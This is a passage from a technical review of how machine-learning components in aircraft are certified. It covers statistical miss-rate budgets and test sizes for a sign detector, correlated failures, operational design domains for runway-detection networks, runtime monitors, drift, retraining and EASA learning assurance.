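All of this budget is available for the network's own mistakes, because Pai assumes that the camera works, that the images arrive uncorrupted and in order, and that nothing else in view could be mistaken for a "No Entry" sign.

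### From the budget to a miss rate per image

Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. The system needs 6 detections out of 12, so it fails to confirm the sign if there are 7 or more misses. If *p* is the same for every image and the results are independent, the binomial formula gives

P(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

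where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images the network misses. At *p* = 0.1, the term for exactly 7 misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The other terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵.

The total reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement lower, at 0.1, so the network must detect the sign in at least 90% of the images that contain one. Under these assumptions, the system would miss only one sign in 20,000 even if the network missed the sign in one image in ten.

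The tolerable miss rate also depends on the confirmation rule. It would be about 0.087 if the system needed 7 detections and about 0.177 if it needed only 5. The looser rule looks better only because the calculation leaves out false alarms, which a looser rule makes more likely. Pai concedes that the requirements are too optimistic until they cover false alarms.

Dmitriev and colleagues required 5 detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19, using a Poisson distribution that Pai considers poorly justified. For that combination, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

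### How many test images the developers need

Developers cannot observe *p* directly, but they can count the network's misses on a test set. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the two are likely to differ. With *η* independent samples from the conditions of use, the probability that the measured rate is off by more than a tolerance *ε* is at most *δ*, where

*δ* = 2 e^(−2*ηε*²), so that *η* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

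The margin for error is 0.024, the difference between the tolerable rate of 0.124 and the required rate of 0.1. Pai sets *ε* to half of this margin, 0.012, and *δ* to 0.001. The formula then gives a sample size of 26,393 independent images.

The value of *δ* means that at most one test set in a thousand would give the developers an estimate that is off by more than the tolerance. Pai chose it to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but *δ* describes the test rather than the flights, so there is no particular reason for the two probabilities to be similar.

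Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, which makes it pessimistic. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would need only about 6,800 images for the same tolerance. Under either method, halving the tolerance quadruples the number of images needed.

These formulas apply to images not used in training. A bound calculated from the training data must also account for the network's ability to memorise that data, which makes a useful bound much harder to obtain. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that EASA recognises in its guidance that such bounds are typically too loose for large networks.

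*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) had already proposed that hazard analyses use a bound on the error instead of the measured error. It also distinguishes an error, which is one wrong answer, from a failure, in which the component can no longer do its job. The braking system needs a similar distinction because it can safely miss one image in an encounter but not seven.

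### Functions that output a number

The runway networks described earlier estimate a distance and an angle, so they are nearly always off by some amount, unlike a sign detector, which is either right or wrong. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, handles such functions with an *exceedance rate*, the share of test samples on which the error is larger than a safety threshold. This rate estimates the failure probability if the test data represent the conditions of use, the reference answers are accurate, the conditions do not change over time, and an error beyond the threshold amounts to a failure.

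The thesis proposes upper limits of 10% for minor failures, 5% for major, 3% for hazardous and 1% for catastrophic, each reduced by a margin for generalisation. Dalla Corte requires a *δ* of 0.0001. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of half a percentage point would then require about 198,000 independent samples.

These limits reflect what a well-trained network can achieve, whereas the braking example works down from the safety objective. The permitted exceedance rate falls by a factor of 10 from minor to catastrophic severity, while the FAA's limits for large aeroplanes fall by a factor of a million. Dalla Corte expects monitors, fallback functions and human oversight to make up the difference. The 1% limit is therefore a condition for using the network in a larger design, and it would be a mistake to enter it in a fault tree as if it satisfied the objective.

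### When the twelve images share a cause

The weak point in the braking calculation is its assumption that the network's misses are independent. Twelve images of a sign taken within 1.2 seconds look much alike, as successive images of a runway do, so a network that misses the sign in one image is more likely to miss it in the others. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar effect in separately written programs, which tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

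In each row of the table below, the network misses 10% of sign images on average, so it meets the per-image requirement. The rows differ only in how the misses are spread over encounters. The middle rows are invented cases in which some encounters happen in poor conditions, where the network misses half the images. Within each encounter in these rows, misses are independent.

| Spread of the misses | Probability of missing a sign | Compared with the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
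|---|---|---|
| Independent, with the same rate in every encounter | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| Poor conditions in 1 encounter in 100 | 0.0039 | About 20 times |
| Poor conditions in 1 encounter in 10 | 0.039 | About 190 times |
| All 12 images missed or none | 0.1 | 500 times |

If the network misses the sign in every image of even a small fraction of encounters, the probability of missing a sign can exceed its budget. Suppose this happens in a fraction *c* of encounters, and that in the rest, misses are independent, at a rate of 0.1. The probability of missing a sign is then *c* + (1 − *c*) × 5 × 10⁻⁵. This stays below 2 × 10⁻⁴ only if *c* is below about 1.5 in 10,000.

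An average over images would not reveal a problem of that size, because encounters that rare add less than 0.00015 to the overall miss rate. The test's tolerance is 0.012, at least 80 times larger.

Tightening the objective shows how strongly the tolerable miss rate depends on the assumption that images fail independently. If the limit were a thousand times stricter, at 2 × 10⁻⁷, the binomial formula would tolerate a miss rate of about 0.044 per image, compared with 0.124 before. The tolerable rate falls by less than a factor of three because the formula behaves like an AND gate with seven inputs, making the probability of a missed sign roughly proportional to *p*⁷. If all 12 images shared their causes of failure, the miss rate per image would have to fall by a factor of a thousand.

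Correlation between images also weakens the test. The 26,393 images would make up about 2,200 encounters of 12 images each. If the network gets all the images in an encounter right or all of them wrong, there are only about 2,200 independent samples. The tolerance then grows from 0.012 to about 0.042, so the true miss rate could be 0.14 when the measured rate is 0.1. That is above the tolerable 0.124, even before accounting for correlation's effect on the confirmation rule.

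### Using the model to specify but not to verify

Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated and that the binomial model's conditions are not met, but replies that the model serves only to specify requirements. To verify those requirements, developers must test the system on realistic, correlated sequences of images rather than infer the result from the binomial formula.

This rule is sound as long as the developers test the requirement on whole encounters. One of the ten requirements in the example is that the probability of missing a sign must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the developers show this on realistic sequences, correlation within an encounter no longer matters, because the result already includes its effect. The evidence then comes from the test on whole encounters, and the rate of 0.1 per image is only a target that helps the developers build a network likely to pass.

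Pai also makes the stronger claim that the derived requirements meet the objective "by construction" and represent the tolerable worst case. Pai argues that random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is consistently wrong. But if consistent error is worse than random error, requirements derived from random error do not cover the worst case. The network in the last row of the table is a counterexample, because it meets the requirement per image but exceeds the limit by a factor of 500.

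The difference matters when one company builds the aircraft system and another supplies the network. If the contract specified only a 90% detection rate on 26,393 images, the supplier could meet it and still deliver an unusable detector. The contract would also need to limit the share of encounters with seven or more misses.

The example also requires the network to miss at most 18.7% of the images in an encounter. Pai obtains this figure by adding one standard deviation to the average number of misses. The requirement would catch a long run of misses, but it is too strict to apply to every encounter. At a miss rate of exactly 0.1, with independent images, the network would break it in one encounter out of nine by missing three or more of the 12 images. The system would still confirm the sign in nearly all of those encounters.

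### Testing whole encounters

Developers can test the objective directly by running the complete detector on many separate encounters and counting the signs it fails to confirm. If the true probability of failure is *q*, the chance of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the probability is no higher than *q*, this chance must be at most 0.05, so *n* must be about 3/*q*. For 99% confidence, *n* is about 4.6/*q*. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508 that uses essentially the same figures.

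| Objective | Trials or hours without a failure, 95% confidence | 99% confidence | Meaning of the 95% figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter | 15,000 | 23,000 | 7,500 flights with two signs each |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years of continuous operation |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years of continuous operation |

The objective for the sign detector is achievable. The test needs fewer encounters than the earlier calculation needed independent images, and it does not assume that images within an encounter are independent. But the encounters must be independent of each other, and 15,000 passes by the same few signs in the same week would be far from independent.

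A good network can still fail this test. If its true probability of missing a sign is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowed maximum, it has a 47% chance of completing 15,000 encounters without a miss. After one miss, the developers could continue to about 23,700 encounters and still claim 95% confidence if the network missed no more signs, provided they had planned the test that way. If they retrain the network instead, they have to start the test again, because the result applies only to the version they tested.

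Testing is impractical for verifying a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁹, even with many copies of the system. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system had this probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years to produce a single failure.

Correcting faults during the test and extrapolating the improvement does not help much. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to meet the goal, and finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years.

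They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. A sign detector resembles such a system in that it encounters two signs per flight and a computer can process stored images around the clock. This removes processing time as an obstacle, but developers still have to collect millions or billions of independent encounters and know the right answer for each.

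Simulation could supply the necessary tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. But the test equipment may be faulty, and so may the *oracle*, the program or person that decides whether each answer is correct. For a camera network, simulated images may also lack features that would confuse it in real ones. If the simulator never draws rubber marks on the runway paint, for example, even a billion successful simulated approaches are little evidence that the network can handle them.

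### Getting more from each test

Developers can run fewer tests by concentrating on conditions where failures are likely. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss and Kochenderfer (2023) fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next conditions to test. They correct for this uneven selection with importance sampling, which weights each result by how common its conditions are in service relative to the tests. For example, if low sun occurs in 1% of approaches but half of the tests, each failure in low sun counts as 0.02 of a failure.

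They tried the method on several problems, including a neural network that detects runways, and obtained more accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer samples. In 2023 the method was being used to supplement the FAA certification of learned components for an autonomous cargo aircraft. However, the weights depend on the assumed frequencies. If low sun occurs in 3% of approaches rather than an assumed 1%, failures in low sun contribute three times as much as estimated.

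When a function has few enough possible inputs, developers can check them all instead of sampling. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* applies this to networks that replace large tables of correct answers. The developers compare the network with the table at every entry and store each deviation, so no unknown errors remain at those points. This would not work for camera images, because nobody has a table of the right answers and there are too many images to check. Even if each of the 128 squares in the runway system's reduced images could only be black or white, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ possible images.

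### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have built similar ones or have good reason to trust their methods. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with new evidence, to work out how much this knowledge could help.

They first considered an observer with almost no prior knowledge. After *t* hours without a failure, this observer should expect a 50% chance of another *t* hours without one. To be 50% confident that a system will run for a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch it run that long without one.

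They then asked what prior belief would give a median of a million hours after a test of only a thousand. In one of their examples, the observer must already have given the program a 46% chance of running for a million hours without failure. The test raises this only to 50%, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior belief. But for the sign detector, 15,000 encounters without a failure would be strong evidence even to someone who began with no opinion.

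A good record with the same development method does not justify such a strong prior belief. If a method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the estimate is 92%, assuming the new project is similar to the old ones. There are few earlier projects involving learned functions in aircraft.

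For conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating good development practice as evidence that a program may contain no faults. A program with a reasonable chance of being fault-free might never fail, so its failure rate need not be measured. This argument does not apply to the sign detector, because the requirement allows the network to miss one image in ten and its developers already know that it makes mistakes.

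Engineers can also design the larger system so that it does not need such a reliable component. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s that did not let anyone assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. They later denied proposing a universal limit of this kind, since what engineers can show depends on the system and the available evidence. If engineers can justify a failure probability no lower than 10⁻⁴ for a learned function whose failure would contribute to a catastrophic condition with a limit of 10⁻⁹, other parts of the fault tree must supply the remaining factor of 100,000, and their failures must be independent of the learned function's.

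## Operational design domain: describing the conditions a learned function is meant for

A failure probability for a learned function holds only for particular conditions of use. The operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which the learned component is meant to work and how often each should occur. The term comes from the car industry, which uses it for a complete driving system. EASA uses it only for the learned component and its immediate processing, and calls the conditions for the surrounding system the operational domain.

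Aviation already has other descriptions of how and where an aircraft will fly, and a network's training data is in effect another. The table compares these descriptions for a camera system that finds the runway during landing.

| Description | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | Who uses the system, for which tasks, and who does what | The system estimates the aircraft's position on final approach, and the pilot takes over if it fails |
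| Operating envelope | The conditions in which the aircraft may fly | Landings by day and night, with or without snow |
| ODD | The conditions in which the network is meant to work | Daylight landings, within three nautical miles of a runway with standard markings |
| Training distribution | What the developers' images contain, and in what proportions | Images of 22 runways in clear weather |

A night landing is within this envelope but outside the ODD. A snowy runway in daylight is within the ODD even though no training image shows snow. Training data can also fall outside the ODD. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) built a public dataset, LARD, around the ODD of a runway camera, as they describe in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* When Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked LARD's 12,212 synthetic training images for *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches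 for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, they found that only 7,868 (64%) were within the ODD's limits on the aircraft's position and attitude.

### Why ranges need frequencies

A test result holds in service only if the test images are similar in kind to the images met in service and appear in similar proportions. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, treats this similarity as a prerequisite for any guarantee about performance on new data. The bound used to set the size of the sign detector's test also depends on it.

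Suppose that a network makes errors on 1% of images in clear air and 8% in mist, and that its operational design domain (ODD) allows both. Its overall error rate depends on how often there is mist. The rate is 1.35% if 5% of approaches have mist and 3.1% if 30% do, so the ODD must specify how often conditions occur as well as the range allowed.

Developers who do not know the local weather could report the two rates separately and use the worse one in the safety assessment. The 8% figure would hold for any mixture of clear air and mist, but it might be too high to meet the objective. They would also need enough test images in each condition.

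### From a flight envelope to an ODD

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the conditions for the whole aircraft and allocates part of them to each layer of the design, down to the network. It describes each layer's operational design domain with three groups of parameters. Environmental parameters include temperature and brightness, and operational parameters include speed and pitch. System health parameters specify whether the function must cope with faults such as a failed sensor.

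One example is a learned function for take-off, specified for speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The developers have too little data from airports below sea level, so they limit the network to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The rest of the system must then handle those airports another way. The speed limit may also be wrong, since heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the function is meant for them, experience in service would show that the limit should have been Mach 0.5.

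Kaakai and colleagues sort data by where it falls relative to the ODD.

| Category | Meaning | Example for the take-off network |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet |
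| Inlier | Moved inside the ODD by a data error | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD as written, but only because a parameter is missing | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, in unusually warm air |

Some combinations of individually valid values cannot occur. An aircraft cannot be standing still at 15,000 feet, because no airport has a runway that high. An ODD therefore has to describe which values can occur together as well as the range of each parameter.

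Novelty is the most troublesome category. In the example, the ODD leaves out air temperature, so a network trained in cooler air can receive a pair of values that looks normal and respond in a way that suits different conditions. A monitor may be unable to detect such data in flight, as Kaakai and colleagues point out, because if the developers had known which feature to look for, they would have made it a parameter.

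### A collision-avoidance case

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) turns EASA's broad objectives into a procedure. Developers write the concept of operations and the operational domain, then divide the system into functions to identify which ones use learning. They write an operational design domain for each learned component and use it to help choose the network's inputs.

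The operational design domain (ODD) is a table with one attribute per row. Each row marks the attribute as included or excluded and lists its range, unit, statistical distribution and the sensor that measures it. Anything missing from the table is assumed to be irrelevant to the system, and the developers have to check that assumption.

Werner and colleagues apply the procedure to PyCASX, an experimental system that warns pilots of a possible collision. It compresses large tables of advice into neural networks, one for vertical manoeuvres and another for horizontal ones. The system's operational domain covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The vertical network needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, so its ODD replaces the altitude range with a difference of up to 10,000 feet either way. This limit follows from the ODD's limits on vertical speed and time, since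 the difference changes by 10,000 feet in 60 seconds if one aircraft climbs at 5,000 feet per minute while the other descends at the same rate.

The horizontal network's table has 18 attributes, while an earlier ODD for the same use, from an EASA research project called MLEAP, had six. The additions include the type of the other aircraft and how fast the pilot's own aircraft can turn. If the ODD didn't specify the type of the other aircraft, the developers might collect encounters with helicopters, which manoeuvre differently and may call for different advice.

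Werner and colleagues judged that they fully met eight of the eleven EASA requirements they considered and partly met the other three. Their case study also shows how an ODD can look complete without being usable. Their ODD sets the pilot's reaction time to exactly zero seconds, following earlier research, and the GPS error to none. No real flight meets either condition, so the ODD, read literally, excludes every flight.

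Werner and colleagues leave the distribution column empty except for attributes with a constant value. They expect to fill it in after collecting the data, but a distribution copied from a dataset will always match it, so it can't be used to check that dataset. They find EASA's guidance unclear on whether developers may derive an ODD from data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) takes this approach, which can identify conditions that experts forgot but misses any that nobody recorded.

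The table format also gives each attribute its own range, so it cannot express limits that depend on each other. A table for the take-off example would include the impossible case of an aircraft parked at 15,000 feet. EASA expects the operational domain to include dependencies between attributes where they matter.

### Counting combinations for a runway camera

The ODD that Cappi and colleagues wrote for their runway camera starts with ranges for six parameters. The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the aiming point on the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the centre line. Its yaw and roll are within 10 degrees either way, and its pitch is between 0 and 8 degrees nose-down.

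They then narrowed the ODD. The runway had to have the usual stripes at its threshold and be fully visible, and the aircraft could be on the approach path of only one runway. They also limited it to clear daylight because their image source, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. They later added a flight simulator that could, which made this last limit unnecessary.

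Dividing each of the six ranges into ten equal intervals gives 10⁶ combinations. The table shows how many of them the 7,868 usable LARD images would cover if the images were spread evenly and at random.

| Parameters considered together | Possible combinations | Share with at least one image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | Practically all |
| 3 | 20,000 | 99.96% |
| 4 | 150,000 | 54% |
| 5 | 600,000 | 8% |
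| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.8% |

The images are therefore likely to expose a weakness that depends on two or three parameters, but could easily miss one that depends on five. Adding five kinds of weather, four kinds of light and three runway surfaces would multiply the million combinations by 60.

The images also show only 27 runways. Dario and colleagues put all the images of a runway in the same set, either training or validation, because they are so similar. The dataset may cover the aircraft's position well, but for anything that depends on how the runway or its surroundings look, it has closer to 27 independent samples than to 7,868.

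### The highway beside the airport

Suppose an aircraft approaches an airport in clear daylight, with all six parameters near the middle of their ranges. The only runway is fully visible, but the network marks a straight highway alongside the airport as the runway.

This approach satisfies every condition in the ODD. The six parameters describe only where the aircraft is relative to the runway, not what else is in view. More images from other positions would not help unless one of the airports happened to have a similar highway nearby.

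Cappi and colleagues discuss this confusion but do not measure how often it occurs. They suggest that experts list the visual features that matter. A runway must have a four-sided outline and certain markings. A control tower or tyre marks may help identify it, while the colour of the surrounding fields should make no difference. They also list features that rule out a runway, such as cars, traffic signs and a central divider.

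These features are hard to see from far away. At three nautical miles, a runway 45 metres wide spans about half a degree, roughly the width of the full moon in the sky. The runway's markings and the cars on a highway may not be visible at that distance, in which case the runway and the highway both look like long pale strips with clear edges. The developers could add "highway in view" as a seventh parameter, but they might then also need parameters for canals and long rows of greenhouses.

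### What MLEAP found about data

Cappi and colleagues call a dataset *complete* if it covers the ODD, and *representative* if it also contains each condition in the specified proportion. These aims can conflict. In a representative set of 7,868 images, a condition that occurs on one approach in a thousand would appear about eight times. More examples would help developers train and test for that condition, but would make the set unrepresentative unless they weighted the results.

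EASA commissioned the MLEAP project to find practical ways to check such properties. The companies Airbus Protect and Numalis and the French testing laboratory LNE carried it out over two years, using three test cases. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024) summarises the results.

| Test case | Data | Performance target |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions | Speech in several accents | 10% word error rate |
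| Finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft | Images | 95% accuracy |
| Avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft | Tables of numbers | Complete agreement with the tables |

The project identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness, but none of the methods it tested could isolate even a few of them. The methods gave some useful results for tables and images, though experts had to interpret them, and no useful results for speech. The project recommends using the ODD to decide what data to collect and the trained network's errors to find out what is missing. For example, sorting the runway system's test errors by lighting exposed its weakness at night.

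Galibert and colleagues also tested mathematical bounds on how much worse a network might perform on new data. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, which developers normally use for camera images. Two attempts to correct for unbalanced data in the collision-avoidance case did not clearly improve generalisation. The project team also questioned what 95% accuracy means when nobody knows how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed.

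### Can anyone list the conditions for an image?

The highway example points to a general objection to requiring a complete list of the conditions that affect the network. Developers use machine learning for images because nobody can write down everything that distinguishes a runway from its surroundings, and a complete list would come close to doing so. Cappi and colleagues accept that the list could be endless, depending on its level of detail, and Dario and colleagues note that learning is mostly useful where a full specification is impossible.

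Expert review can improve the list of conditions, but experts may overlook those that would confuse the learned function but not a person. Engineers can also deal with an incomplete list by trying to detect unfamiliar images in flight, restricting where the function operates, or learning from data collected in service.

### How well detectors work on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of check on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not been trained on. The position check rejects an image if the aircraft is outside the six ranges. The appearance check rejects it if its brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The internal check compares values from the network's last layer before the output with the values that layer produced for correct detections in training.

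The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, partly because the test was strict. The network's box counted as correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. All figures in the table are percentages of the whole test set.

| Checks used | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
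| Position | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Appearance | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the checks catch nearly half of the errors, but they also reject 40.8% of all images. The errors they catch amount to 9.7% of all images, compared with 8.2% if the same number of images were rejected at random. Among the outputs that pass, the error rate falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The internal check is the most selective, since 38% of the outputs it rejects are wrong. For the other two checks, about 22% are wrong, barely above the network's overall error rate.

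The appearance check does better on images that Dario and colleagues deliberately degraded, although the results vary widely.

| Degradation | Network wrong | Wrong outputs accepted after the appearance check | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong random noise | 81.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 |
| Strong brightening | 60.5 | 0.0 | 39.5 |
| Strong fog | 29.3 | 1.2 | 66.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 |

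The check on four measured image properties rejects every image with strong noise or brightening. It also rejects nearly every image with strong fog, even though the network is still right on 70.7% of them. Frosted blur nearly doubles the network's error rate, but the check misses most of the errors, presumably because the blur leaves the four properties within their usual ranges. The internal check is poor at catching errors on degraded images. With strong noise, it catches only 4.7 of the 81.6 points of error.

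These were simple detectors, chosen to illustrate the three types, and better ones may exist. Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks reject too many good outputs for use in a safety-critical system. Even an improved appearance check would only detect unusual images, and a network can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one. For example, an image of a sunny approach with a highway in view has normal brightness and colour, so the check would accept it even if the network got it wrong.

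*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific internal check. Developers would identify the features inside the network that support a correct position estimate, and the check would discard any estimate made without them. This could catch a confident but unsupported estimate from an ordinary-looking image. It might still miss the highway if the features that respond to a runway's edges also respond to a road's. Monitors that act on commands or the aircraft's state avoid this problem because they do not evaluate the image.

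### Tighter limits and data from service

Restricting the ODD is effective when someone can check the restriction. Pilots and air traffic control know whether it is daytime, and GPS can show whether the aircraft is within the permitted approach path. Fog patches and a dirty lens are harder to detect. Dario and colleagues' position check could not enforce the daylight and weather limits because the LARD data does not record weather or lighting.

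A list of approved runways could exclude the highway, though tighter limits on the six parameters would not. If the ODD covered only 20 named runways, the developers could fly and photograph each approach and would probably notice the highway. They would still have to deal with snow, construction and changing seasons, and the system would be useless at any other airport, including one needed in an emergency.

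Data from aircraft in service can reveal conditions too rare to appear in development. A condition that occurs on one approach in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test campaign of 1,000 approaches. A fleet of 50 aircraft, each landing four times a day, would encounter it about every 50 days. Kaakai and colleagues propose using such encounters to add parameters to the ODD or change the ranges of existing ones.

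Unlike the other two methods, this one exposes the fleet to the hazard before the developers know about it. This is reasonable for a function that only advises a pilot or runs in the background without controlling anything. An aircraft that relied on the network to land would need some other protection from the first encounter onwards. The operator also has to notice the error, for instance by comparing the network's position estimates with GPS records after each flight.

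### Drift and monitoring

A frozen network's error rate may change after approval even though its weights do not. For example, an airline may start flying to mistier airports, a camera lens may become scratched, or an airport may change its markings. Such a change in the conditions or in the right answers is called drift.

Operators can detect drift in a known parameter by counting. Suppose the ODD puts the frequency of mist at 5% of approaches, and the true figure has risen to 8%. After 100 approaches, the operator would typically have seen mist on about eight instead of five, a difference that could easily be chance. After about 850, the difference would typically be four standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance.

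Detecting the change from the network's errors would take much longer. With the error rates from the earlier example, the extra mist raises the overall rate only from 1.35% to 1.56%. At one output per approach, the operator would need about 48,000 approaches to detect this rise with the same confidence. Both figures assume that approaches are independent, so landings on the same misty morning would count for less.

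Counting how often conditions occur cannot reveal drift in a condition the ODD omits. If a new highway opens beside an airport, the six parameters keep their usual distributions while the network performs worse. Operators therefore need to check the network's outputs as well as its inputs, even though this is slower. EASA wants learned systems to record data for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigations.

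### What retraining does to earlier evidence

When monitoring reveals a weakness, the obvious remedy is to add suitable images and retrain the network. EASA's 2024 guidance applies to models that are frozen at the time of approval, and a retrained network has different weights. The hazard assessment, the ODD and the labelled images remain useful if the function and its conditions have not changed. The measured error rates and any mathematical proofs about the network's behaviour apply only to the old network. An internal check built from the old network's values must be rebuilt and retested.

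The new network can fail less often overall and still be worse in some conditions. Suppose the old version fails on 100 of 10,000 test images and the new one fails on 60. If 20 of those 60 are images that the old version handled correctly, and all 20 come from one airport, the update has made landings there less safe. The developers would have to compare the two versions image by image to find this out.

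Developers also have to be careful about reusing the test set. Cima and colleagues allow several models to be evaluated on the same test data, but warn that without careful control this can invalidate the guarantees. If the developers fix ten versions in advance and each test has at most a 0.1% chance of being misleading, the chance that any of the ten tests is misleading is at most 1%. This calculation no longer holds if they look at which test images the network got wrong and retrain it to correct those errors. The test images have then influenced the network, so the developers need new ones to measure its error rate.

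## Development assurance: replacing traceable code with evidence about learning

Development assurance is meant to prevent or expose mistakes made during development. For hand-written software, it depends largely on people being able to read the code. Nobody can read a trained network in the same way, so nobody could tell by looking at one whether, for example, its developers had reused their test images for training.

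### How engineers check ordinary code

The emergency braking system contains some ordinary code, including the rule that confirms a sign if it is detected in at least 6 of 12 consecutive images. A programmer can write this rule in a few lines that count the detections and compare the total with 6.

*Traceability* links each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code to the requirement it serves. A reviewer can use these links to confirm that each requirement has been implemented and to find code that no requirement calls for, such as a line left over from another project that silences the alert when the parking-brake sensor fails.

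*Structural coverage* measures how much of a program the tests have run. Developers write the tests from the requirements, and because no requirement mentions the parking-brake sensor, the tests never run the leftover line that uses it. The coverage report shows this gap, and the developers must either delete the line or add the missing requirement and test. At level C, the software guideline DO-178C requires the tests to run every statement. At level B, the tests must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

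Full coverage does not prove that a program is correct. If the programmer writes "more than 6" instead of "at least 6", the tests can run every line and still miss the mistake, unless one of them has exactly 6 detections. Coverage is useful mainly because it finds behaviour that nobody intended or tested.

### Why these checks reveal little about weights

The code that runs a network is short and conventional, and a reviewer can trace all of it. But what the network detects depends on its weights, which are just numbers the code reads in.

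Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test can achieve 100% coverage, because every input exercises every node to some degree. Two networks can run exactly the same lines of code even if one finds every sign and the other finds none.

Traceability has a similar problem because no group of weights corresponds to "detect signs in low sun", so a reviewer cannot notice that this ability is missing. Developers also cannot simply delete an unwanted behaviour, such as ignoring signs with a shadow across them, because it has no separate line of code and may depend on weights that also help the network detect other signs.

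SAE and EUROCAE set up their joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), also known as AIR6988 or ER-022, assessed whether existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems were compatible with machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that existing methods were not sufficient on their own.

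Besides the gap in traceability, the standards did not address whether training data are complete, correct and representative, although a network's quality depends heavily on this. Conventional tests were poorly suited to finding unintended behaviour, and designers and users might be unable to explain a network's output. Ordinary systems that received this output would also have to handle its statistical uncertainty.

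### Learning assurance

EASA's approach, which it calls *learning assurance*, is to examine the learning as well as the code. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the agency wanted assurance to shift towards the correctness and completeness of the data, and towards the learning and its verification. The definition of learning assurance builds on that of ordinary development assurance, adding that the component must reach a specified level of performance, work on new inputs and tolerate disturbances.

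Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and the matching tests going up the right. EASA's 2024 Concept Paper extends this to a W, in which developers specify, train and verify a model on the ground, then implement it on the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

### Requirements and data

A network can meet its requirements and still be unsafe if the requirements are wrong. EASA therefore expects requirements that cover the learned component's safety, function, interfaces, monitoring, operational design domain (ODD) and data quality. Experts review these requirements. For the sign detector, they should catch a contract that limits the miss rate per image but not the share of signs that are never detected.

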